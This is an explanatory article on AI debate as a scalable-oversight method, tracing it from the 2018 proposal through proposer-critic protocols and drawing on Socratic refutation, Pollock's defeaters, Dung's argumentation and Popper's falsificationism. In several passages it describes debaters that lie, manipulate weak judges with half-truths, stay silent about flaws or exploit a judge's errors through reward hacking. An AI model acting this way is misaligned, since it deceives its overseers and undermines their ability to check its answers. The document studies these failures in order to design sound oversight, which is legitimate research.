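# Debate protocols for AI oversight and whether one-sided challenge can verify answers

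## Debate as a way for people to check AI answers

AI debate is one of several proposed approaches to scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI models supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which made the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as one of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

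AI can produce more work than people can check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems, produced by an internal model, and withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Anyone who wants to rely on one of the other 719 needs a way to find out whether it also has errors. Checking can also be too expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage of a contract has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, and only people can judge whether it is. But no developer can afford to have experts read a whole contract closely for a single training example.

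The hope behind debate is that judging an argument about an answer takes less skill than judging the answer. Irving and colleagues start with things people cannot do but can recognise when they see them, such as a robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, but a second AI system might point it out, so that the person only has to decide whether the flaw is real. If that is also too hard, the first system can reply to the objection, and the second to the reply, until the disagreement comes down to something a person can settle. They compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any amateur, is a good one. But another copy of AlphaZero can answer the move, and the two can play on to the end, when the amateur can count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement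 that went with the paper, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

A judge of this kind matters most while a model is still in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training then favours outputs like those that scored well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces a model that sounds truthful, whether or not it is. Where an answer key exists, developers can reward correct answers directly, without a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks that have no answer key, including summaries of very long documents and open-ended research. A weak judge is a poor substitute for an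 answer key because the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is known as reward hacking. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presents debate as a possible way to give correct rewards to systems whose behaviour people cannot efficiently judge.

### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner based on an instruction, such as to prefer the debater who said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. A single model can play both sides and improve by playing against itself, which also keeps the sides roughly equal in strength.

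"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had forgotten, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The complete case for an answer would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only the branch that two strong opponents consider decisive. For the same reason, a debater who changes course loses. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she concedes that Bali was a sufficient objection to Alaska. With perfect play and a judge capable only of quick computations, the game can in theory settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that includes perfect play in many board games.

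Debate relies on the assumption that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is Irving and colleagues' central claim. If the claim holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win, so training should push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter and say that the answer may vary with the kind of question being debated. They worry, for instance, that people will believe whatever they want to hear, or will fail to follow a debate about concepts they do not understand. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on either condition.

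Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in prose, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image classifier to act as the judge and guess a digit from a few non-black pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image and each committed to a digit, one right and one wrong. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible wrong digits. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, an early sign that it matters whether a debater has to commit to a position.

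The experiment did not fully test the central claim, because the players could not lie about a pixel. It showed that a truthful choice of evidence tends to beat a misleading one. The players' only advantage over the judge was that they had more information. As Irving later remarked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, debaters have to be better than the judge in some respect, and an advantage in reasoning may not behave like an advantage in knowledge. Later experiments used debaters who argue in words, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe those results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

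### Four ways to arrange the dispute

Irving and colleagues gave both debaters the same job, but much of the later research gives them different ones. The defender states a claim and must support it, and the challenger tests it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms in one of its proofs. Elsewhere the defender is called Alice, prover, proposer or generator, and the challenger is called Bob or critic. A protocol is a one-sided challenge if the challenger may question or fault the claim without having to defend a rival answer. This is one of several arrangements, which differ mainly in what each party has to do to win.

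| Arrangement | Who speaks to the judge | Who must defend a position | Who can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric debate | Two debaters | Both, each for its own answer | Either debater, at the other's expense |
| Consultancy | One consultant, who also takes the judge's questions | The consultant | The consultant, by persuading the judge |
| Proposer-critic debate | A proposer and a critic | The proposer; the critic supports only its verdict on the proposer's answer | Either party |
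| Questioning by the judge alone | One model, in reply to the judge's checks | The model | No one competes; the claim passes or fails |

A real program makes the differences easier to see. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Jon Bentley published a version in the 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*, proved it correct and then tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a bug, and that Bloch's own version in the standard Java software had contained the same bug for about nine years.

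The fault is in the line that finds the middle of the remaining range by adding the positions of its low and high ends and halving the sum. Java's ordinary integers can't exceed 2,147,483,647. When the program searches for something in the upper half of a list of two billion entries, the low end is at position 1,000,000,000 and the high end at 1,999,999,999 by the second step. Their sum is too big, so it wraps round to a negative number, and the program crashes when it tries to read an entry at a negative position. A model might present this program to a judge who isn't a programmer and claim that it works on every sorted list.

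In a symmetric debate, a second model argues that the program is faulty and wins by citing the two-billion-entry list. Once told the largest value a Java int can hold, the judge only has to do one addition. Defending the rival answer is easy for the second model when the question is yes-or-no, as it is here. It is harder when the question is how to write a binary search, because each debater must then propose its own program and can lose over a bug in it, even after finding the bug in the other's program.

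Michael and colleagues devised consultancy, which is debate without the opponent, as a comparison condition for debate and as a worst case of training on human feedback. They assign a single consultant one of two answers, the right one half of the time, and let the judge ask questions. A consultant assigned to defend Bentley's program could cite strong evidence, including a published proof. The judge could ask about anything, but would have to think to ask about lists with more than a billion entries. In a milder version, open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it produced itself.

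*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests proposer-critic debate on programming problems, among others. The critic reads the proposer's answer, agrees or disagrees with it, and argues for that verdict without writing a program of its own. To show that the binary search fails, the critic needs to give the two positions and their sum, but it doesn't have to fix the code. Kenton and colleagues put the two models in more direct competition. They poll the judge, a weaker model, eight times and reward each side by its share of the votes, so if six votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The critic therefore gains by turning the judge against an answer, even a correct one.

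In the remaining case, the judge questions a single model with no critic to help, as in consultancy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) changes how the judge decides, so that persuasion no longer counts. The judge accepts the claim only after it has passed enough checks and rejects it at the first failure. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing any fault, however cleverly the model answers. In the paper's example, a conference schedule is claimed to have no clashes. If it has to meet 50 requirements and the organiser picks one at random to check, a schedule with a clash has at least a 1 in 50 chance of failing. The judge has no such check for the binary search program, which will pass every test on a thousand random lists of up to a million entries each.

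### Exposing errors and certifying truth

In complexity theory, a protocol of this sort should have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest defender of a true claim can win, whatever the challenger does. Soundness means that the judge rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the defender does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a judge could simply accept every claim or reject every claim. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require both. The judge should accept true claims with a probability above one half and false claims with a probability below one half, by fixed margins. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes both kinds of error rarer.

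Their definition of soundness lets the defender cheat in any way but assumes an honest challenger who plays the strategy the protocol prescribes. If the challenger is lazy or not good enough, the definition does not rule out false claims being accepted. A proof that a good strategy exists also does not show that a model will learn it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that the theoretical literature has concentrated on whether a judge could check an answer and largely ignored whether training would teach a model to find it.

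Discussions of debate often conflate two aims that this condition separates, exposing errors and certifying truth. A challenger who produces the two-billion-entry list has refuted the claim about binary search, even if the challenger is dishonest or doesn't know how to fix the program, because the judge can redo the addition. To certify a claim, however, the judge has to infer from the lack of a demonstrated fault that the claim is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 plan for models already in use depends on this inference. The two models debate with no person present, and the user trusts the first model's answer as long as the second points out no flaw.

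Bentley's program would have earned that trust for twenty years. Bloch published several repairs in 2006 but would not say that even the repaired program was free of bugs, writing "we strongly suspect so, but we don't know". An engineer at Nokia later noticed that the repair for C and C++ relied on an addition whose result the official C standard leaves undefined when the sum is too large, and Bloch replaced it in February 2008. Until the engineer found this fault, anyone could challenge the claim that the repair was correct, but no one had shown it to be wrong. What can a judge conclude about such a claim?

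## Questions, refutations and counter-arguments

A judge can draw different conclusions about a claim depending on how it was challenged. Asking "How do you know?" gives the judge no reason to think the claim is false. Arguing for a different answer does, though it may not identify a flaw in the defender's argument.

### Contradictions in the defender's answers

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks people who claim to understand some moral matter to state a view, and then questions them about it. Scholars call this method the elenchus. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates the original Greek word as "putting to the test" or "refutation". Aristotle's *Topics* gives rules for a similar exercise, in which a questioner tries to make an answerer contradict a thesis the answerer has agreed to defend. As in one-sided challenge, the questioner needs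 no rival thesis. Aristotle remarks in *Sophistical Refutations* that Socrates asked questions but did not answer them, because he admitted he did not know.

Most recent work on the elenchus responds to an account that Gregory Vlastos published in 1983. Wolfsdorf's *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) sets out its steps. The answerer states a thesis that Socrates thinks false. Socrates gets the answerer to agree to further premises, which neither of them argues for. He then shows that these premises contradict the thesis, the answerer accepts this, and Socrates declares the thesis false. In the *Charmides*, for example, Charmides says that sound-mindedness is restraint, but he also agrees that sound-mindedness is always fine and that restraint sometimes isn't. These premises imply that sound-mindedness can't be restraint, so he and Socrates drop the definition.

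But Charmides has made three statements that can't all be true, and nothing in the conversation shows which one is false. He could keep his definition and decide that restraint is always a fine thing. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus", and it resembles the Duhem problem in science, where a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. Socrates seems to have noticed the problem with the elenchus. Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, quotes a passage from the *Protagoras* in which Socrates asks Protagoras which of two conflicting statements they should give up. Socrates then rejects the one Protagoras had proposed, without having shown that it was false.

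Vlastos's solution was that Socrates believed anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. If Charmides took back a premise, Socrates could find others that led to the same result. His only evidence for this was that it had always worked so far. Richard Kraut replied that Socrates has a finite stock of arguments and can't know that he will always have another. Kraut also thought that Socrates doesn't need another, because every argument starts from some undefended premises and can still be a proof if they are true. Vlastos then conceded that only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, supports his solution. In the earlier dialogues, Socrates picks premises so reasonable that the answerer never takes them back.

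Potter also objects that a person who removes contradictions by giving up beliefs may give up the only true belief that conflicted with an error, and end up consistent but wrong. The same could happen to an AI model that learns to avoid contradicting itself.

Another scholar, Benson, thinks that Socrates is directly challenging the answerer's claim to know, and that the thesis may still be true. Someone who knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it, so a contradiction shows that the answerer does not know it. This conclusion is weaker than a refutation of the thesis, but a judge can rely on it without working out which statement was false. If an AI contradicts itself about a medical diagnosis, the diagnosis may still be right, but the judge should no longer accept it on the AI's word.

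A judge can sometimes tell which of the conflicting statements is false by checking the other admissions. Suppose the defender of Bentley's binary search program claims that it works on every sorted list. Under questioning, the defender agrees that a list can have two billion entries, that the program adds two positions together before halving the sum, and that it crashes if the sum is too big for a Java int. These statements conflict, as Charmides's did, but Charmides and Socrates had nowhere to look up whether restraint is always a fine thing. Here the judge can find the addition in the program and look up the limit in Java's documentation, so the defender has to give up the original claim.

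### Counter-arguments and undercutting objections

A challenger who does more than ask questions can attack either the conclusion or the reasoning behind it. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction in his work on defeaters, which are pieces of information that should make a person withdraw a previously reasonable conclusion. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to believe the opposite. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater because it attacks the step from what Herbert said to what is true. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert might be right by accident. But Herbert's word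 is no longer strong evidence, so it is reasonable again to conclude that all swans are white.

*Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations* (Walton, 2009) classifies challenges by how much they achieve. An objection is any response that calls for an answer, and can be a question. A rebuttal is an argument meant to show that another argument is defective, and both of Pollock's kinds of defeater count as rebuttals. A refutation is a rebuttal that succeeds, so the defender has to give up the argument. A counter-argument, which is Pollock's rebutting defeater, can therefore be strong without being a refutation.

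The binary search program shows how each kind of challenge affects a claim. This time the defender supports the claim with the published proof.

The challenger might begin by asking whether the proof allows for the largest number that a Java int can hold. The judge then knows where to look for a possible error, but the question alone does not reduce the support for the claim.

Next, the challenger might make an undercutting objection. The proof assumes that adding two positions and halving the sum gives their average. That is true of ordinary whole numbers, but a Java int has a maximum, so the proof does not establish that the Java program works. The program might still work, for instance if no list is ever long enough for the limit to matter. The objection removes the proof's support for the claim but leaves any support from test runs.

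The challenger could instead argue for the opposite conclusion. For example, it could argue that the program does not work on every sorted list because a customer's server crashed while the program was searching a very long one. The crash is a reason to think the claim is false, but it does not identify a fault in the program or the proof, and bad memory could have caused it. The judge has to weigh the crash against the proof, and the crash counts for more if the challenger has already undercut the proof. To refute the claim, the challenger still has to give the two positions whose sum is too big.

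Pollock also points out that rebutting works in both directions but undercutting does not. If the crash is evidence against the program, then the proof is evidence that something else caused the crash. But the proof doesn't answer the objection that it ignores the limit on ints. When two opposed arguments are equally good, Pollock thinks a person should believe neither. If Jones says that it is raining and Smith, who is just as reliable, says that it isn't, we should form no view about the weather. A dishonest challenger can therefore stop a judge from accepting a true claim just by making an equally convincing case for a false one that contradicts it.

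An undercutting objection may demand more of the judge than a counter-argument does. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has argued that such an objection works only in combination with a person's beliefs about what their conclusion is based on. Casullo (2018) rejects this argument in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. If Sturgeon is right, a judge that had forgotten why it trusted the program might not react to an objection to the proof.

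A challenger can also use counter-arguments to avoid looking for a fault in the defender's argument. The alignment researcher Abram Demski gives an example in the discussion after Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The defender says 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3, and 1 + 3 = 4. The challenger says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the defender asks which step is wrong, the challenger replies that it doesn't know, but that one must be, given its own argument. It then asks the defender to find the mistake in the challenger's argument instead. If the defender agrees, the challenger can support 2 + 3 = 6 with 2 + 4 = 7, and so on until time runs out. Requiring the challenger to dispute one of the defender's steps would prevent this, and protocols with cross-examination do require it.

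### The burden of proof

When the challenger only asks a question and the defender can't answer it, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when neither side has proved its case. Walton notes that some questions defeat an argument until the defender answers them, while others do so only if the questioner backs them with evidence. He also describes the argumentation theorist Erik Krabbe's distinction between a plain challenge, which only expresses doubt, and a bound challenge, which gives a specific reason for it. "Why should I trust this proof?" is a plain challenge. "Does this proof allow for the largest Java int?" comes closer to a bound one and gives the judge a specific case to check.

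If every unanswered question counted against the defender, the protocol would not be complete, because a challenger could always defeat an honest defender of a true claim. As Kraut pointed out, every argument rests on some premises that no one has argued for, so the challenger could keep asking "why?" until the defender had no answer left.

The alternative is to let an unanswered statement stand. Debates about long computations depend on this rule. If a defender says that the first 500 entries in a set of accounts add up to £80,000, the judge accepts the total without checking it, on the assumption that the challenger would have objected if it were wrong. Demski says this requires the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest. That may well be false early in training, when both models still get a lot wrong, and Demski does not want judges to have to pretend that answers are honest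 when most of them aren't. Another participant replied that the judge would only have to trust answers that the opponent leaves unchallenged. But the opponent may also have missed the errors in those answers.

Neither rule works for some questions. Demski's example is what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose it was fish and no evidence survives. If the defender has to prove the claim, "fish" loses even though it is true. If the challenger has to disprove it, "fish" stands, but so would a false answer such as "figs". Rohin Shah, who argued with Demski in the comments, thought an honest debater would say that no one can answer the question from what is known, and would challenge the opponent to do better. The debater can defend that answer, but it is about the evidence rather than what Plato ate.

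### Working out which arguments survive

Once arguments attack one another several levels deep, it becomes hard to see which of them a judge should accept. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, turned this into a calculation, starting from the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The calculation ignores what the arguments are about and uses only a list of them and a record of which attacks which. Here are four about the binary search program:

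- **P:** There is a published proof of the program, so it works on every sorted list.
- **U:** The proof ignores the largest number a Java int can hold, so it does not show that the program works.
- **R:** No one has a list long enough for that limit to matter.
- **L:** One of our customers has a list of two billion entries.

U attacks P, R attacks U, and L attacks R. An argument is acceptable relative to a set S if S contains an attack on each of its attackers. Let F(S) be all the arguments that are acceptable relative to S. The most cautious judge starts with the empty set and applies F until nothing changes, which yields what Dung calls the grounded extension:

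F(∅) = {L}, because nothing attacks L.

F({L}) = {L, U}, because L attacks R, the only attacker of U.

F({L, U}) = {L, U}, because neither L nor U attacks U, so nothing defends P.

The judge accepts L and U, and rejects the proof, P, as a reason to trust the program. Without L, nothing attacks R, which defends P against U, so the judge accepts R and P. This happens if the debate is limited to three statements or if the challenger has never heard of the customer.

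Counter-arguments give a different result. Suppose the only two arguments are that the program works because it passed thousands of tests, and that it doesn't work because a customer's server crashed. Each attacks the other and nothing else defends either, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung's example pairs the argument that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker with the argument that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. A less cautious judge could accept either argument, since each defends itself by attacking the other, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one. In Pollock's terms, the judge should have no view on whether Nixon was a pacifist.

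The calculation also treats every attack as equally strong, so one bad objection can defeat a good proof if no one answers it. Dstl, the research laboratory of Britain's defence ministry, writes in an introduction to Dung's method that this kind of argumentation is about consistency rather than truth. L survives because nothing attacks it, and would survive even if the challenger had invented the customer.

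### Defeaters for every bad argument

An honest debater therefore needs a good reply whenever the opponent says something false. Demski's essay assumes the debater will have one. It starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that if an outcome would violate people's values, someone could explain to them why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater, in a looser sense than Pollock's. A person with a reliable supply of defeaters could safely choose among an AI's proposals, or at least avoid the worst ones.

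But developers can't get this supply of defeaters just by training a second AI to argue against proposals, because it might learn to talk people out of almost anything. So Demski also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too, and so do bad defeaters of those. It would then be possible to explain why any bad argument is bad. The aim is to design the game so that a player never gains by using an argument that the opponent can defeat.

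This gives debate a different purpose from its purpose in the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues treat each exchange as extending what the judge can work out, up to PSPACE, while Demski uses the exchanges to correct the judge's mistakes. In one example, a person asks an AI to plan an efficient route and approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distances. The second AI's job is to point this out. Demski claims only that such a debate could handle problems like those in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

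Vojtech Kovarik had already described debate in a similar way in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). A second AI earns 1 point if it finds what looks like a flaw in the first AI's answer. Otherwise, the first AI earns the point. The second AI will also point out things that only look like flaws, so the first AI has to be able to reply.

Kovarik argues that the game must remain zero-sum. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the 5% is a rise from 50% to 55% when the judge isn't confused. If a confused judge declares a draw worth half a win, a debater who mentions the flaw scores 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 on average, compared with 0.5 for staying silent. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, mentioning the flaw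 scores only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so the debater does better by staying silent. Kovarik expects almost any departure from zero-sum rewards to create some conflict between exposing flaws and protecting the debaters' joint reward.

Demski comes to the opposite conclusion. In Demski's game, the judge scores each statement as a player makes it, assuming no one will defeat it later. A player who seems to defeat the previous statement gets +1, and the player who made that statement gets −2. Conceding scores 0. In the essay's example, a person who has found $100 asks how to spend it. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's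 colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second AI concedes. Both AIs finish on −1, so the second would have done better to concede at the start.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate may end before the opponent can reply. Suppose this happens with probability *p*, and the opponent can always defeat a lie if it gets to reply. If the reward and penalty are both 1, a convincing lie earns 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average. This is more than the 0 for conceding, so a player who is losing should lie. If the penalty is 2, the lie earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is worse than conceding when *p* is less than 1/2.

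Shah pointed out that the same penalty can deter an honest player from objecting. Suppose the first player lies, the second knows a true defeater, and the first has a chance *q* of finding a false but convincing reply to it. The second player's expected score for presenting the defeater is then 1 − 2*q*. When *q* is above one half, the second player does better to concede, and the lie goes unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. A judge also can't learn much from a concession, since the second player may concede because the claim is true or because it expects a convincing reply. In the zero-sum version, the second player loses nothing by presenting the defeater.

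Demski later added a note conceding that the essay doesn't "provide much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring". This scoring was meant to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. But if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, a judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one, whatever the scoring. If the player can't always do so, ordinary zero-sum debate may work just as well.

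The assumption that bad arguments have defeaters does not depend on the scoring. Demski defended it by asking what it could mean for an argument to be bad if no one could explain what was wrong with it. That may be a good point about what "bad" means, but Shah observed that debate also needs at least some good arguments to have no convincing defeaters, or the players would have no way to tell good arguments from bad ones. Demski was not willing to assume even that, because people may be so easy to manipulate that, for any claim, some string of words would talk them out of it. Demski fell back on assuming that false defeaters are harder to find than true ones, at least during training. Having to spell this out left Demski somewhat less confident in debate.

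One reader of the essay pointed out that a judge who hears a correct explanation of a flaw must also recognise that it applies to the argument in question. Another argued that explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it. This reader imagined someone with a popular-science knowledge of quantum mechanics who has a week to prepare for a mathematical test, advised by two superintelligent AIs. One AI tries to help the person do well and the other tries to make them do badly, but the person doesn't know which is which. The reader expected the person to fail, because a few well-chosen half-truths would be enough to ruin their understanding.

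In a comment on Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of many alignment proposals, argued more generally that people can reliably judge arguments that other people come up with. He thought this judgement would fail if a powerful AI searched through far more arguments for the ones people rate most highly. He compared this to early search engines, which could find omelette recipes by looking for pages that often used the word "omelet", until advertisers began to fill unrelated pages with it. The AI in Yudkowsky's example has no opponent. Ngo agreed with the reasoning and took it as a point in favour of debate, since an opponent might help people judge more complex arguments than they could alone. Ngo also expected debate to fail eventually, but hoped it would first help researchers find a better method.

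Even a judge who can't be manipulated needs someone to find the flaw in an argument. Demski considers it implausible that a debater could point out any flaw in a very large argument in a single step. In obfuscated arguments, neither side can feasibly locate the error. Simple flaws can also escape notice, as the bug in Bentley's program shows.

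## What surviving criticism shows about a claim

For twenty years no one showed that Bentley's binary search program was faulty, although it was in a textbook where any programmer could check it. The philosopher Karl Popper would not have concluded from this that the program was probably correct. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, argues that scientists make progress by proposing bold hypotheses and trying to refute them. A hypothesis that survives has a good record, but Popper denies that the record makes it true or even probable.

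### Refuting a claim and verifying it

Popper starts the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, from the logical point that seeing white swans, however many, does not prove that all swans are white, while seeing a single black swan proves that some are not. In general, if a theory *t* implies a prediction *p*, and *p* is false, then *t* is false, a rule logicians call modus tollens. No valid rule allows us to infer that a theory is true because its prediction is true.

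"This program works on every sorted list" is a universal claim, like "all swans are white". A million successful test runs can't prove it, but a single failure, such as on a list of two billion entries, refutes it.

The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns. Finding one would prove that they exist, but failing to see one in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. If a defender claims that a computer network has a security hole, it makes sense to ask the defender to point to it, because a challenger could search for years without being able to rule it out. It makes sense to ask the challenger to find a hole when the defender claims there are none.

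Popper's asymmetry identifies what would settle a question, but it gives no reason to favour one answer before then. People sometimes treat it as though it did, a habit the mathematician Olle Häggström calls "vulgopopperianism". He describes two colleagues who treated superintelligent machines like black swans and assumed, until someone built one, that no one could do so this century. He pointed out that someone with the opposite preference could assume such machines are achievable until shown proof of a specific obstacle. Anyone who trusted Bentley's program only because no one had found a bug was reasoning in the same way.

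### Corroboration

In Popper's account, scientists test a hypothesis by deducing predictions from it, especially ones that contradict the current theory, and comparing them with experimental results. Popper calls a hypothesis that passes "corroborated". It has to pass severe tests, not just fit the known facts, because anyone can make up any number of hypotheses that fit them. Popper compares "all crows are black" with the value that Robert Millikan measured for the charge of the electron. People have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge, but Popper considers Millikan's hypothesis better corroborated because a precise number is much easier to prove wrong.

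Each further test therefore adds less support, unless it is very different from the earlier ones. Trying Bentley's program on a thousand random lists of up to a million entries is much the same test repeated, but a list of two billion entries is a new test. In a later note, Popper also required that the tests be sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis. By that standard, a claim gains no support when the challenger raises only objections that the defender can easily answer.

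Corroboration can also change over time, because it depends on the test results that people have accepted so far. Although Bentley's claim was always false, its record was good in 1986 and bad in 2006.

Popper gives two main arguments against treating a theory's good record as a probability. The first is that if passing tests made a theory probable, some general principle would have to connect the two. That principle can't be a truth of logic, since a theory can pass every test so far and still be false. It would therefore need support from experience, which would require a further principle, and so on without end. Calling the first principle merely probable doesn't stop the regress.

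The other argument compares claims of different strength. "This program works on every sorted list" implies "this program works on every sorted list of up to a thousand entries", so no evidence can make the first claim more probable than the second. But the first rules out more, so it is easier to test severely and can become better corroborated. Popper concludes that corroboration can't be probability, and that people who want their statements to be as probable as possible should say as little as possible. Palmists and soothsayers come close to this by making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

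If a judge rewards an AI defender for surviving criticism, the AI could learn to claim less or to make claims that no result would contradict. In *Science*, an essay on how scientific theories differ from others, Popper recalls people who saw confirmations of Freud's and similar theories everywhere. They attributed other people's disbelief to class interest or untreated repressions. Because they counted even disagreement as support, no criticism could harm the theories, so surviving criticism was no evidence that they were true.

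### Criticism in place of justification

Popper also extended these ideas from science to all knowledge, in a position called critical rationalism, which he first sketched in 1945. Traditional rationalists hold that people should accept only what argument or experience justifies. Popper objected that nothing justifies this rule, so people who follow it should reject it (Miller, 2007, *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*). He then described the choice to be rational as "an irrational faith in reason". William Bartley, a student of Popper's, thought this conceded too much. If rationality doesn't require justification, adopting a position without it isn't irrational, but holding on to the position after it has failed serious criticism is.

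Miller accepts that a continued failure to find fault with critical rationalism "does nothing to secure it", and that the same goes for the rules of logic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues plan to let users trust an answer when a second model finds no flaw in it. On Miller's view, the second model can rule out bad answers, but its failure to find a flaw is no reason to trust the answers that remain.

Alan Musgrave, another critical rationalist, wants a theory of when it is reasonable to believe something. Musgrave admits that the defence of this theory is circular, but argues that any general theory of reasonable belief would have the same problem. Musgrave thinks that if Miller is right, critical rationalism is just another name for irrationalism. Miller replies that people should use reason to catch errors and otherwise rely on their own judgement. This advice is little help to the judge in an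 AI debate, who needs the debate because their own judgement isn't good enough.

The physicist David Deutsch, who also builds on Popper, adds that a good explanation must itself be hard to vary. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, recounts Deutsch's example of a Greek myth that attributed the seasons to the periodic sadness of the goddess Demeter. A storyteller could substitute another god or change Demeter's moods to match any weather. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Apart from a few quantities such as the angle of the tilt, it follows from geometry, so no one can adjust it to fit whatever happens. It is more impressive when an explanation like this survives criticism, because its defender had little room to change it.

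Deutsch's test can expose weak arguments that no one has refuted. "This program works because an expert wrote it" would equally support a faulty program by the same expert. But Elton points out that no one has turned the idea into a formal measure. Someone would first have to say which changes count as variations of an explanation, since enough changes can turn any explanation into any other. A judge therefore has to decide case by case how easily a defender could have used the same kind of argument to support a different answer.

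### Objections to Popper's account

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no prediction follows from a single hypothesis, so the crash of the customer's server does not show which assumption was wrong. Vlastos found the same difficulty in Socrates's refutations. Popper agrees that a failed prediction refutes only the whole set of assumptions used to derive it. Scientists then have to guess which one is wrong and test that guess separately. If all the assumptions except a new one have done well in other tests, the new one is the natural one to suspect. Popper also warns that the wrong assumption may look harmless, as the ordinary idea of simultaneity did before Einstein gave it up. Bentley's proof also relied on an assumption that looked harmless, that a computer can add any two positions correctly.

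The observations that refute a theory can themselves be wrong. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) describes this objection, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos pressed. An astronomer's observations are only as reliable as the telescope and the theory of optics behind it. Popper answers that scientists stop testing when they reach statements they can easily check and agree on, and that anyone may reopen the question later. He compares science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure, even though the piles have not reached solid ground.

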